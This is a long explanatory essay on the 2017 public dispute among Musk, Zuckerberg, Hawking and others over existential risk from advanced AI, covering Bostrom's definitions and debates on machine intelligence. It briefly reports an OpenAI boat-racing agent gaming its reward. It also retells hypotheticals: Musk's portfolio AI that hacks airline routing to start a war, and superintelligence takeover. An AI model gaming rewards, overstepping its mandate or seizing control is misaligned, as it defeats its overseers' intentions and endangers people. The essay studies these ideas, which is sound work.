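# Threat or Opportunity: The 2017 Dispute over Existential Risk from Advanced AI among Technology Leaders and Physicists

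## The 2017 dispute: who spoke, when, and what AI could do then

In 2017 technology executives, physicists and AI researchers disagreed in public over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threatens humanity or is mainly an opportunity. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, warned of the threat to the largest audience. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, called such talk irresponsible. Two physicists, Stephen Hawking of Cambridge and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had published their own warning in 2014, and a third, Michio Kaku, weighed Musk's view against Zuckerberg's on television. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google, took the prospect of superhuman machines as seriously as Musk did but looked forward to them. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the danger was made up.

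The press mostly presented the dispute as a fight between two billionaires, whose exchange lasted three days in July. The broader argument was much older, and many participants had already signed the same letter or attended the same meeting.

### The terms

Musk and Zuckerberg used "AI" to mean different things. Musk was warning about machines that nobody had built yet. According to the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg disagree* (2017), Zuckerberg used the word as a catch-all for software with some AI component, such as Jarvis, the assistant he had built for his home. Parts of Jarvis were AI in a stricter sense, because it handled speech with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples.

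Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing the board game Go or recognising faces. All AI in use in 2017 was narrow, including Jarvis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine able to do nearly any intellectual task a human can. A superintelligence would be an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, and this is what Musk feared. He called it an existential risk, a technical term for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

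Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a long *New York Times* article on the quarrel, describes a small failure of alignment. OpenAI, a research laboratory that Musk helped to found, trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system won points while spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. The points were a stand-in for racing well, but the system learned to collect them without racing well. This was harmless in a video game, but people who worried about superintelligence feared the same mistake in a machine that nobody could switch off or outwit.

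### The run-up, 2014 and 2015

On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* published *Stephen Hawking: "Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence"*, an article by Hawking, Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell. Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, was the only one of the four who worked in AI; the others were physicists. The Hollywood film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, prompted the article. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history, and that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and possibly the last. They thought the world was responding to AI more or less as if aliens had sent word that they would arrive in a few decades and people had merely replied that they would leave the lights on. They said only a handful of non-profit institutes were doing serious research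 on the matter. One of these was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found that year.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, also published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Metz thought the book had an outsized effect on the discussion, and added that some would call it fear-mongering. On 2 August that year, Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a phrase that people associated with him for years.

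Zuckerberg thought this alarmist. On 19 November 2014 he had Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, together with two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives. The Facebook group tried to change Musk's mind and failed. Yann LeCun, who led the laboratory, later recalled Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Metz first reported the dinner in June 2018. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk would discuss it in detail, so the only named witness is LeCun, who was there to argue against Musk. LeCun also said that Musk telephoned him a few weeks later to ask for the names of top AI researchers who might work on Tesla's self-driving car.

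From 2 to 4 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and funders together in Puerto Rico. On 11 January it announced an open letter signed by people from industry and universities. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, summarized their claim that rapid progress made it timely to research how to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. Hawking and Musk signed, as did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, who thought the media's one-sided attention to the risks was harming the field's reputation.

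He could sign because the wording was mild. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentions huge potential benefits and "avoiding potential pitfalls". Tegmark had circulated it to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who did not. The signatures therefore show wide support for safety research but are poor evidence of how many signatories expected a catastrophe. The research agenda that came with the letter uses stronger language and raises the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems as a question to study.

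According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Musk announced a $10 million gift on 15 January in support of the letter. The money was for research grants, which the institute was to administer.

OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Sam Altman, of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, as co-chairs. Fortune (2015) put the donations at $1 billion, of which the organisation expected to spend only a tiny fraction in its first years. Metz wrote that the founders' explicit goal was to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. OpenAI (2015) described its purpose in slightly milder terms, as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, and said that as a non-profit company it would not need to make a financial return. The wording of this announcement differs between two copies. On OpenAI's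 website the founders want AI distributed "as broadly and evenly" as possible, but the copy that Conn (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute on the same day, in *OpenAI Announced*, has "as is possible safely".

### 2017 in order

The year's first event was a private conference that the Future of Life Institute held from 5 to 8 January at Asilomar, a hotel on the Californian coast where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss whether their work might do harm. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the programme, the sponsors (Musk among them) and the attendees. The attendees included LeCun, Etzioni, Bostrom, Russell, Kurzweil, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Zuckerberg, Hawking, Kaku and Brooks are not listed. The participants produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a list of aims for the conduct of AI research and the use of its results.

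On the morning of Saturday 7 January, Hassabis, Kurzweil and LeCun gave talks on whether and when human-level AI would come. The afternoon session, "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", included a panel of nine: Musk, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Russell, Hassabis, the computer scientist Bart Selman, the philosopher David Chalmers, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster. Asked in turn whether superintelligence was possible, the panellists said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No". Metz reports that the audience laughed because everyone knew he thought it both possible and very dangerous. Later in the discussion, Musk said that the world was heading either for superintelligence or for the end of civilisation.

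This scene is weak evidence of consensus, though people often retell it as a sign of one. LeCun and Etzioni, the two best-known sceptics of the alarm at the conference, were on the morning's panel but not this one. Panelists who answered yes to "possible" were also not committing themselves to a date or to the view that there was a danger.

Musk raised the matter with politicians on 15 July, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs, according to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). Musk answered seriously that robots would do everything better than people, but he was more worried that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He wanted regulators to act before AI caused harm.

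The line that made headlines was Musk's description of AI as "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", quoted by Morris (2017) in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a blog's transcript of the exchange on AI, includes his sentence about existential risk but not those words. Musk also told the governors that he had seen the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned. In the transcript he never says what he had seen, so his listeners had to take his word for it.

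Zuckerberg responded eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, while taking viewers' questions in a live Facebook broadcast from his backyard (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*). *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes him as saying that he was "really optimistic" about AI, that he did not understand the "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that their talk was in some ways "pretty irresponsible". He argued that panic could hold back benefits such as self-driving cars and better health care. Lui, like nearly everyone else, took the remark as an attack on Musk, but Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, pointed out that Zuckerberg had not singled him out.

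Musk seems to have taken the remarks as aimed at him. Early on Tuesday 25 July, a Twitter user posted a link to a business-news story about the broadcast, and Musk replied: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He was probably referring to their dinner in 2014, which the public did not yet know about. Another user asked him to give sceptics some strong arguments in a blog post, and he answered that a film on the subject was coming soon (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*).

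That evening Zuckerberg wrote a post about deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most of the recent progress, and what it could do for medicine and transport. He did not mention Musk, but he did mention that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a top computer vision conference, which Vanian took as a reply to the word "limited". Some researchers were more direct. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, told *Wired* that many of them had tried to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers, without success.

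The exchange drew a lot of attention but contains very little argument. Neither man said what a machine would have to be able to do to be dangerous, or why machines would or would not become able to do it. The reasoning is in longer talks, articles and books, several of them by people not named in the July headlines.

CNN turned to Kaku at once. The video address on Kaku's official website contains the date 25 July, the day of Musk's tweet. The programme notice, *Kaku on Musk-Zuckerberg AI Debate* (2017), frames the question as whether AI is "a major threat to humankind or a major opportunity". Much of the public encountered the question in that form. The choice is awkward. Hawking, Tegmark and their co-authors saw no contradiction in writing in 2014 that AI might be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

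Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, his book on AI and the future of life, in August. Hawking spoke on the subject again in Lisbon on 6 November, four months before his death.

The dispute continued in March 2018, when Brooks debated Harris at a conference that Amazon and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, held in Palm Springs. Harris said that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks told him, and he implied that no evidence could prove such a claim right or wrong. Hassabis, who had said yes on the Asilomar panel, told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme.

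### What AI could do in 2017

AI systems of the time were good at perception and games. *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, mentions devices that understood speech, increasingly fluent translation, and programs that recognised images better than people did. The most famous success was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. DeepMind announced on 27 January 2016 that it had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and a few months later it beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. Metz writes that top researchers had expected this to take another ten years, and LeCun had called such a machine unlikely two weeks before the announcement. But AlphaGo could only play Go. Researchers could make image recognisers detect objects that were not there. Tesla's driving software was in use during a fatal crash in Florida in May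 2016. No program could keep up an open-ended conversation, reason dependably about an unfamiliar problem, or freely apply what it had learned in one field to another.

As of late 2026, a single general-purpose model can converse on almost any subject, write working software, solve problems in research mathematics and carry out tasks that would take a skilled person hours. No system in use in 2017 came close to this. People still dispute whether such models count as AGI.

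## What each speaker meant by a threat to humanity

In the summer of 2017 Musk warned of a risk to civilisation and Zuckerberg complained about doomsday scenarios, but neither said exactly how bad an outcome would have to be to qualify as either. Losing a job to a robot, dying in a war started by software, and human extinction are very different outcomes, and evidence that one is likely is not evidence that the others are. Fifteen years earlier, Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book Musk had recommended, had proposed a way to distinguish them.

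### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is endurable if the victims can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

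Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the idea and added time to the scale. The harm now has to reach all or almost all future generations. He listed four ways this could happen:

- Human extinction.
- Permanent stagnation: people survive but never reach "technological maturity", which means nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible.
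- Flawed realisation: they reach maturity, but in a way that wastes most of what the future could have been worth and that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: they reach maturity with good prospects and later lose them for good.

The last two depend on a judgement about what is worth having, and Bostrom admits that this makes existential risk partly a moral concept.

The definition puts great weight on permanence. Bostrom explains why with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time, there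 could be at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value adds up. Bostrom says he assumes this for simplicity, and he argues that several other moral views also give reasons to prevent extinction.

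Something can be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense even if no one has proved that it can happen. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because people did not yet know enough to rule it out. By this standard, Musk could have been right to call AI an existential risk in 2017 even if the chance of disaster was tiny.

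No one can estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from past cases because, as the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, points out, none has ever occurred. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total risk from all causes below 25%. In 2013 he reported that estimates of 10–20% for this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question. He called both figures subjective.

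### Harms that fall short of it

Mass unemployment is not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom classifies even major global recessions as endurable risks, and the loss of millions of jobs to machines would also be endurable unless it led to something permanent.

Autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a human decision, are harder to place on Bostrom's scale. A conventional world war would be horrible but endurable on that scale, because humanity could eventually recover. Replacing soldiers with machines doesn't change that by itself, but it would if the war could then kill everyone or set off an all-out nuclear exchange.

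Whether oppression by a few counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how long it lasts. Bostrom classes a decade-long Nazi-style empire as endurable for humanity, though terminal for many of its victims. But he also imagines a small group causing an existential catastrophe by controlling the first superintelligence, choosing its goals, and using it to set up a world government that nobody can overthrow.

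People living at the start of a tyranny could not tell whether it would ever end, which is one reason the definition of existential catastrophe is still under discussion. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define such a catastrophe by what humanity ends up losing or by what people at the time could expect it to lose. A tyranny that looks unshakeable but collapses after three hundred years would be an existential catastrophe by the second standard but not by the first.

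The same goes for the collapse of civilisation. If survivors rebuild, however slowly, the collapse was not existential. Bostrom thinks one might expect them to rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery.

### Musk's examples

Musk told the governors that AI was an existential risk, unlike car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which harmed some people but not society as a whole. This distinction covers how many people would be harmed but not whether they could recover, which is the other half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

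Musk mentioned killer robots and lost jobs in his speech, but neither was clearly his main warning. He used robots killing people in the street to illustrate what it would take to make the public react, as is clear from the report by the technology news site GeekWire, and he discussed jobs because Sandoval asked about them. Straight after predicting that robots will do everything better than people, Musk says "This is really the scariest problem to me." "This" could mean unemployment, but GeekWire took it to mean the rise of AI in general.

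Later, after a question from John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, Musk called AI the biggest risk that civilisation faces, which is close to the line in the headlines. He said the worst danger was "a deep intelligence in the network", which would have no body and could start a war with fake news, fake press releases and forged emails. The e-Discovery Team's transcript ends before this exchange, but a longer one from The Singju Post includes it.

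Musk's example was an AI told to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It buys defence stocks, bets against consumer goods, and then tries to start a war by hacking an airline's routing server, sending a passenger plane over a war zone, and tipping off one side that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk had in mind the Malaysia Airlines jet lost over Ukraine in 2014, though he stressed that he did not think an AI was responsible.

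The disaster in Musk's story is frightening but too small to support his claim. Bostrom does not count even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential catastrophe. For Musk's scenario to qualify, the war would have to become an all-out nuclear one, or the AI would have to keep doing damage that nobody could stop.

The mechanism in Musk's scenario resembles one that Bostrom described in 2002, in which somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In both stories a machine pursues the goal it has been given and people are in the way. But Musk's machine is a skilled hacker, and he gave the governors little reason to think that it would lead to one that could rearrange planets, as Bostrom's can. His evidence of rapid progress was AlphaGo and robots that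 could learn to walk within hours.

In August 2017, when North Korea was in the news, Elon Musk tweeted that AI safety involved "vastly more risk than North Korea", as quoted by Teslarati (2017), a news site about his companies. If he meant existential risk, this was a weak claim, because a limited nuclear war would not meet the definition. If he meant the harm to expect in the next few years, he was comparing an existing weapons programme with machines that nobody had built, and the tweet contains no estimate of the risk from either.

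On 4 September Musk tweeted that competition between countries for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo" (quoted in Gajanan (2017), *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*). This danger comes from governments and does not require a machine that can outwit anyone. Within about seven weeks, Musk had warned of mass unemployment, then of a manipulative program, and finally of a race between states. He may have had superintelligence in mind throughout, since he had talked about it at Asilomar in January, but a governor could not have known that from the speech and the tweets alone.

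### Hawking's three outcomes

Hawking spoke by video at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on its opening night, 6 November. Ingham (2018) quoted the talk at length in the magazine *Factor*. Hawking said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst. He said nobody could know whether AI would help humanity without limit, sideline it, or "conceivably" destroy it.

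Destruction clearly meets Bostrom's definition, but being sidelined might not. People whom machines ignored might live comfortably forever without deciding anything important again. Hawking did not discuss whether that would be a drastic loss of potential, which depends on how much one values humans running their own affairs and on what the machines do with the rest of the future.

He also listed powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and great disruption to the economy. He had just warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, so a listener could easily take these as examples of what he meant. Of the three, only oppression is close to being an existential threat, and only if nobody can ever end it. He then added a different kind of danger, that AI might develop a will of its own and destroy humanity.

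Hawking had said some of this before. University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* contains the text of a speech he gave at a research centre there in October 2016, with the same warnings about weapons and oppression and the same conclusion that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. But in 2016, as in the 2014 newspaper article, he said that the biggest event in history could also be the "last", which means extinction. In Lisbon he changed "last" to "worst", which might describe something people live through.

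He was not predicting either. "I am an optimist," he told the audience, and he thought AI could work in harmony with people if they identified the dangers and prepared for them well in advance.

Hawking's interview with *Wired* a few days earlier was darker. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'* quoted him as saying, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether." He reasoned that since people design computer viruses, someone would design an AI that improves and copies itself, and this would be a new form of life that outperforms humans. The longer extract on Slashdot, a technology discussion site, begins with his statement that AI development needs to move forward, which many reports left out.

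### Whether being replaced is a catastrophe

Under Bostrom's definition, to "replace humans altogether" would not necessarily end everything that matters, although most people would take the phrase to mean that. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species, because he sees no reason to think that the biological species is what people have reason to value. A machine that people built would also have originated on Earth. His two papers describe several futures in which something else replaces *Homo sapiens*, and he does not judge them all the same way.

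In one scenario, people change themselves with technology until they are no longer the same species. This need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they become. Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing this change could be an existential catastrophe.

In another, machines replace biological intelligence and civilisation is rich and capable, but the machines have no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy it. This is his main example of a flawed realisation. A future full of conscious minds much less happy than they could have been would also be flawed.

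A third scenario begins with an upload, a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. The upload improves its own intelligence faster than anyone else can and arranges the world to suit itself. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk too, even though the upload began as a human mind, because such a world would probably achieve only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable.

The difficult case is a takeover by conscious, flourishing machines. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is not an extinction, because intelligent life from Earth continues. Yet Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden extinctions includes a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind, although the superintelligence itself would survive. He seems to assume that such a machine would not be a worthy successor. That is plausible for a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, but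 it is a value judgment, and someone who welcomes machine descendants could reject it.

Killing everyone alive would be a monstrous crime whatever came afterwards, so the puzzle is no comfort to people who expect a violent takeover. It matters more if machines gradually replace humans without killing anyone. Hawking plainly feared that humans would be replaced, but it is unclear from his words in *Wired* whether he meant a violent takeover or a gradual replacement.

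### From "may" to "will"

Reporters turned these remarks into predictions. The worst example is *Stephen Hawking claims AI will destroy humans* (2017), a short item on the trade news site Retail Customer Experience. Directly under the headline, it quotes him as saying that "we cannot know" which of the three outcomes to expect. The site took the quotation from another news report.

Press coverage also overstated what Hawking said in the *Wired* interview. He feared that AI may replace humans, but *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will replace humans* (Cafolla, 2017) presented this as a belief that it will. *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (Price, 2017) likewise said he thinks robots "will actually replace humanity completely". Hawking was partly to blame. He said that someone *will* design a self-copying AI and that it *will* be a new form of life, but used "may" for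 the replacement of humans, a change that a hurried reader could miss.

Other outlets reported Hawking's words correctly but left out half of them. *The Week* used "humanity could be destroyed by AI" in its headline, and *The National*, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, mentioned the "worst event" but not the biggest. *The National* also quoted his December 2014 remark that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", which gave editors some reason to expect doom from him.

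Not every outlet distorted Hawking's remarks. Computerworld's headline mentioned both help and destruction. Detrick's (2017) headline, *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, was also fair, though her article says that Hawking thought AI "would eventually replace humans entirely". TechRadar's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization*, was alarming, but the article explains that he was talking about possibilities and had spoken with as much optimism as caution.

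### Two questions in one

CNN asked Kaku to choose between a major threat and a major opportunity, and even accurate headlines would have left readers with that choice. It combines two questions on which the main speakers differ: how powerful AI will become and how good the result will be.

| Speaker | How powerful will AI become? | How good will the result be? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Better than people at everything | Disastrous unless regulators act early |
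| Hawking | In theory, beyond human intelligence | The best or the worst; nobody can know yet |
| Tegmark (with Hawking, 2014) | Enough to be the biggest event in human history | Possibly the best, possibly the worst |
| Kurzweil | Superhuman | Good; he looked forward to it |
| Zuckerberg | Talked about cars and health care | Good; he was "really optimistic" |
| Brooks | Dismissed Harris's superintelligence scenario as made up | Saw no such danger |

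Kurzweil and Brooks both rejected the alarm, but for nearly opposite reasons. Proof that machines will soon surpass people would seriously weaken Brooks's argument but not Kurzweil's. Musk and Kurzweil expected much the same machines but disagreed about what would follow.

Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed less than their quarrel suggests, at least about narrow AI. Self-driving cars were among the benefits that Zuckerberg wanted to protect from panic. Musk, who was selling cars with driver-assistance software, told the governors in the same session that almost all new cars would drive themselves within ten years. He was enthusiastic about the AI that Zuckerberg was describing but feared a different kind.

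Bostrom's definition also partly supports the optimists. It includes permanent stagnation as well as extinction, so a world that gave up advanced technology for ever and never reached its potential would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Although a delay of a few years to self-driving cars would not qualify, someone who takes existential risk seriously cannot treat a permanent halt as the safe choice.

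## Whether and when machines could match human intelligence

Musk's share-trading program and Hawking's self-copying AI would both have to be at least as intelligent as a person. No machine in 2017 came close, so the warnings depended on the claims that such a machine is possible and that it might arrive soon enough to matter. Someone can accept the first claim and still think the popular predictions of when it will arrive are absurd.

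### The argument from physics

In his October 2016 speech, which the University of Cambridge put online, Hawking said he believed there was "no deep difference between what can be achieved by a biological brain" and what a computer can achieve. He said it followed that computers can in theory emulate human intelligence and exceed it. Ingham reported that Hawking said almost the same in Lisbon a year later.

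The argument is weak as he stated it. Its premise, that brains and computers can achieve the same things, already contains most of the conclusion, and he offered it as a belief. The premise also doesn't show that computers could exceed human intelligence, because they might only equal it. The university's article about the speech supplies the missing step, that machines would be free of biological limits such as small memories and slow chemistry.

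Tegmark gave reasons for the belief. Tegmark (2017), in *Substrate-Independence*, begins with waves. Physicists describe a sound wave with an equation in which the air appears only as one number, the speed of the wave, which is about 300 metres per second:

∂²u/∂t² = v²∇²u

Here u is the disturbance and v is the speed. No other property of oxygen or nitrogen matters, and scientists used the equation long before anyone had shown that atoms exist. Something is substrate independent in this sense if it needs a material to carry it but most details of that material make no difference.

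Computation doesn't depend on a particular material. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 when both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any digital computer out of enough of these gates, and they can make the gates from transistors, optical circuits or anything else that behaves the right way. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a single "universal" machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. According to Tegmark, this is why engineers could keep replacing the insides of computers without rewriting the software, and why intelligence "doesn't require flesh, blood or carbon atoms".

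*Life 3.0* extends the account to memory and learning. Memory needs only something that stays in one of several states until somebody changes it, such as a magnetised spot or a mark on paper. To explain learning, the sive.rs notes on the book describe an artificial neural network, which represents each neuron's state by one number and each connection's strength by another. Each neuron repeatedly combines the numbers it receives, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and applies a simple function to the result. The network learns when a training procedure adjusts the connection strengths. Any computer can do all of this because it is arithmetic.

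Put together, the physicists' case has four premises:

- The brain is a physical system, and human intelligence is something it does.
- What makes the brain intelligent is the way it processes information.
- A universal computer can process information in the same way, given enough memory and time.
- The brain is not the best possible processor, so some machine could do better.

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which makes the premise about information easier to accept. By this definition, a machine that achieves what a person achieves is equally intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. Tegmark also argues that consciousness is substrate independent, which he calls a "radical idea", but the case for intelligent machines doesn't depend on this, because a computer might outdo people at everything without experiencing anything.

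The premise about universal computers is less secure than Tegmark's essay suggests. Turing's proof about computations doesn't show that everything a brain does is a computation, and it would not be if brains use some physical process that no computer can calculate. Most computer scientists think there is no such process, but nobody has proved it.

### Penrose's argument that understanding is not computable

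Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford who once collaborated with Hawking, thinks computers cannot fully match human intelligence. He starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system F is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. For any F that is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". Because F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

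The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the human mind therefore cannot be a computer. If he was right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human, as Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out. Penrose's later version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out from the same encyclopedia, runs roughly as follows:

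1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. So I know something that my own reasoning, as captured by F′, cannot reach. This is a contradiction, and I am not F.

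Penrose's argument applies to any formal system, so he concludes that no computer program reasons as people do. He thinks a change to quantum physics that nobody has yet found will explain the difference.

Most logicians reject the argument. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) says that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is non-mechanical, and that Gödel himself took this view. The obvious weak point is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians make mistakes, and some have trusted axioms that later turned out to be contradictory. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a person were F, we would therefore expect them to feel sure of their own soundness but be unable to prove it.

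The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who debated these questions with Penrose in Minnesota, disagrees with him about both Gödel and quantum mechanics. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson (2016) says that computer scientists' default answer to the title question is "obviously yes". This is evidence only of what they believe about consciousness, so it hardly counts against a mathematical argument.

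Even if Penrose is right, his argument offers limited reassurance. A brain that exploits unknown physics would still be a physical device, and engineers who understood that physics might build another. A machine also does not have to recognise its own Gödel sentence to be better than people at hacking or running a company. AI systems now solve problems in research mathematics, the subject from which Penrose drew his evidence. This does not refute Penrose, who never denied that computers could prove difficult theorems, but the ability he thinks they lack looks less and less important in practice.

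### Whether anyone knows what to build

David Deutsch, another Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computing, accepts that a computer could think as people do, but argues that nobody knows what program it should run. He thinks AGI needs an advance in philosophy that explains how minds create new ideas, which faster computers will not provide.

This fits Deutsch's view of knowledge. The editor's introduction to Deutsch (2019) describes him as a follower of the philosopher Karl Popper, for whom scientific theories are "bold conjectures" that people test against evidence but do not derive from it. If that is right, a program that extracts patterns from data does not do the main part of a scientist's work, however much data it gets.

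But people have often built things before they could explain them, and evolution produced human minds without any philosophy. Engineers have improved neural networks enormously since 2017 with no agreed theory of thought, and the resulting models write programs and proofs that nobody had written before. Deutsch could fairly reply that this is still not the creation of new explanations, and it is hard to say what test would settle the question. If he is right, no one can extrapolate a date for AGI from the growth of computing, because AGI depends on philosophical discoveries whose timing can't be predicted.

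In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks raises the gloomier possibility that humans, presumably like other animals, may not be intelligent enough to understand or build an AI at their own level. The natural reply is again that evolution produced human-level intelligence without understanding anything.

### Kelly's denial that there is a ladder to climb

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea of "smarter than humans". In an essay of 25 April 2017, he argued that there is no single scale of intelligence, although people picture one like loudness, with a mouse at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and a superintelligence off the chart (Kelly, 2017). In his view, nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns,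 which no human could do, but it is less capable in other ways. He described human intelligence as one peculiar bundle of abilities among many and said AI will produce other bundles.

The best reply came in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. It compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is still far better at it than the post's writer, because they beat him at every one of those skills. A machine could likewise be more intelligent than a person by being superior in every dimension. The post concludes that machines may pass people gradually, in one ability after another.

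A reader's comment under the post fairly objected that coaches can identify and measure the skills of a centre fielder, while nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. But the warnings don't depend on a full list. Musk's imagined program needs to be better than people at finance, hacking and deception, even if it is very bad at other tasks, such as remembering where acorns are buried.

Kelly also denied that one mind could be good at everything. He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will do worse than specialised ones at each task. This has proved a poor guide to building AI, since a single general-purpose model can now translate, write software and discuss law better than most of the specialised programs of 2017 could. But specialised systems still do better at some tasks, and general models have odd weaknesses that people do not share, both of which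 fit Kelly's view more closely.

Kelly's most direct challenge to Tegmark is that Turing's result about universal machines assumes unlimited memory and time, which real computers do not have. Two very different machines may in theory be able to do the same computation, but one might take a second and the other a century. Kelly concludes that the only way to get very human-like thought is to run it on very human-like tissue. He adds that this would not be worthwhile, because people can already make a human in nine months.

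Kelly's point about time is correct, and the physicists' argument doesn't address cost. But his conclusion goes too far, because a different material can be faster as well as slower, and transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. His conclusion also concerns only human-like thinking. As the Princeton CITP post says of Kelly's whole list, a superintelligence wouldn't have to resemble people to outperform them.

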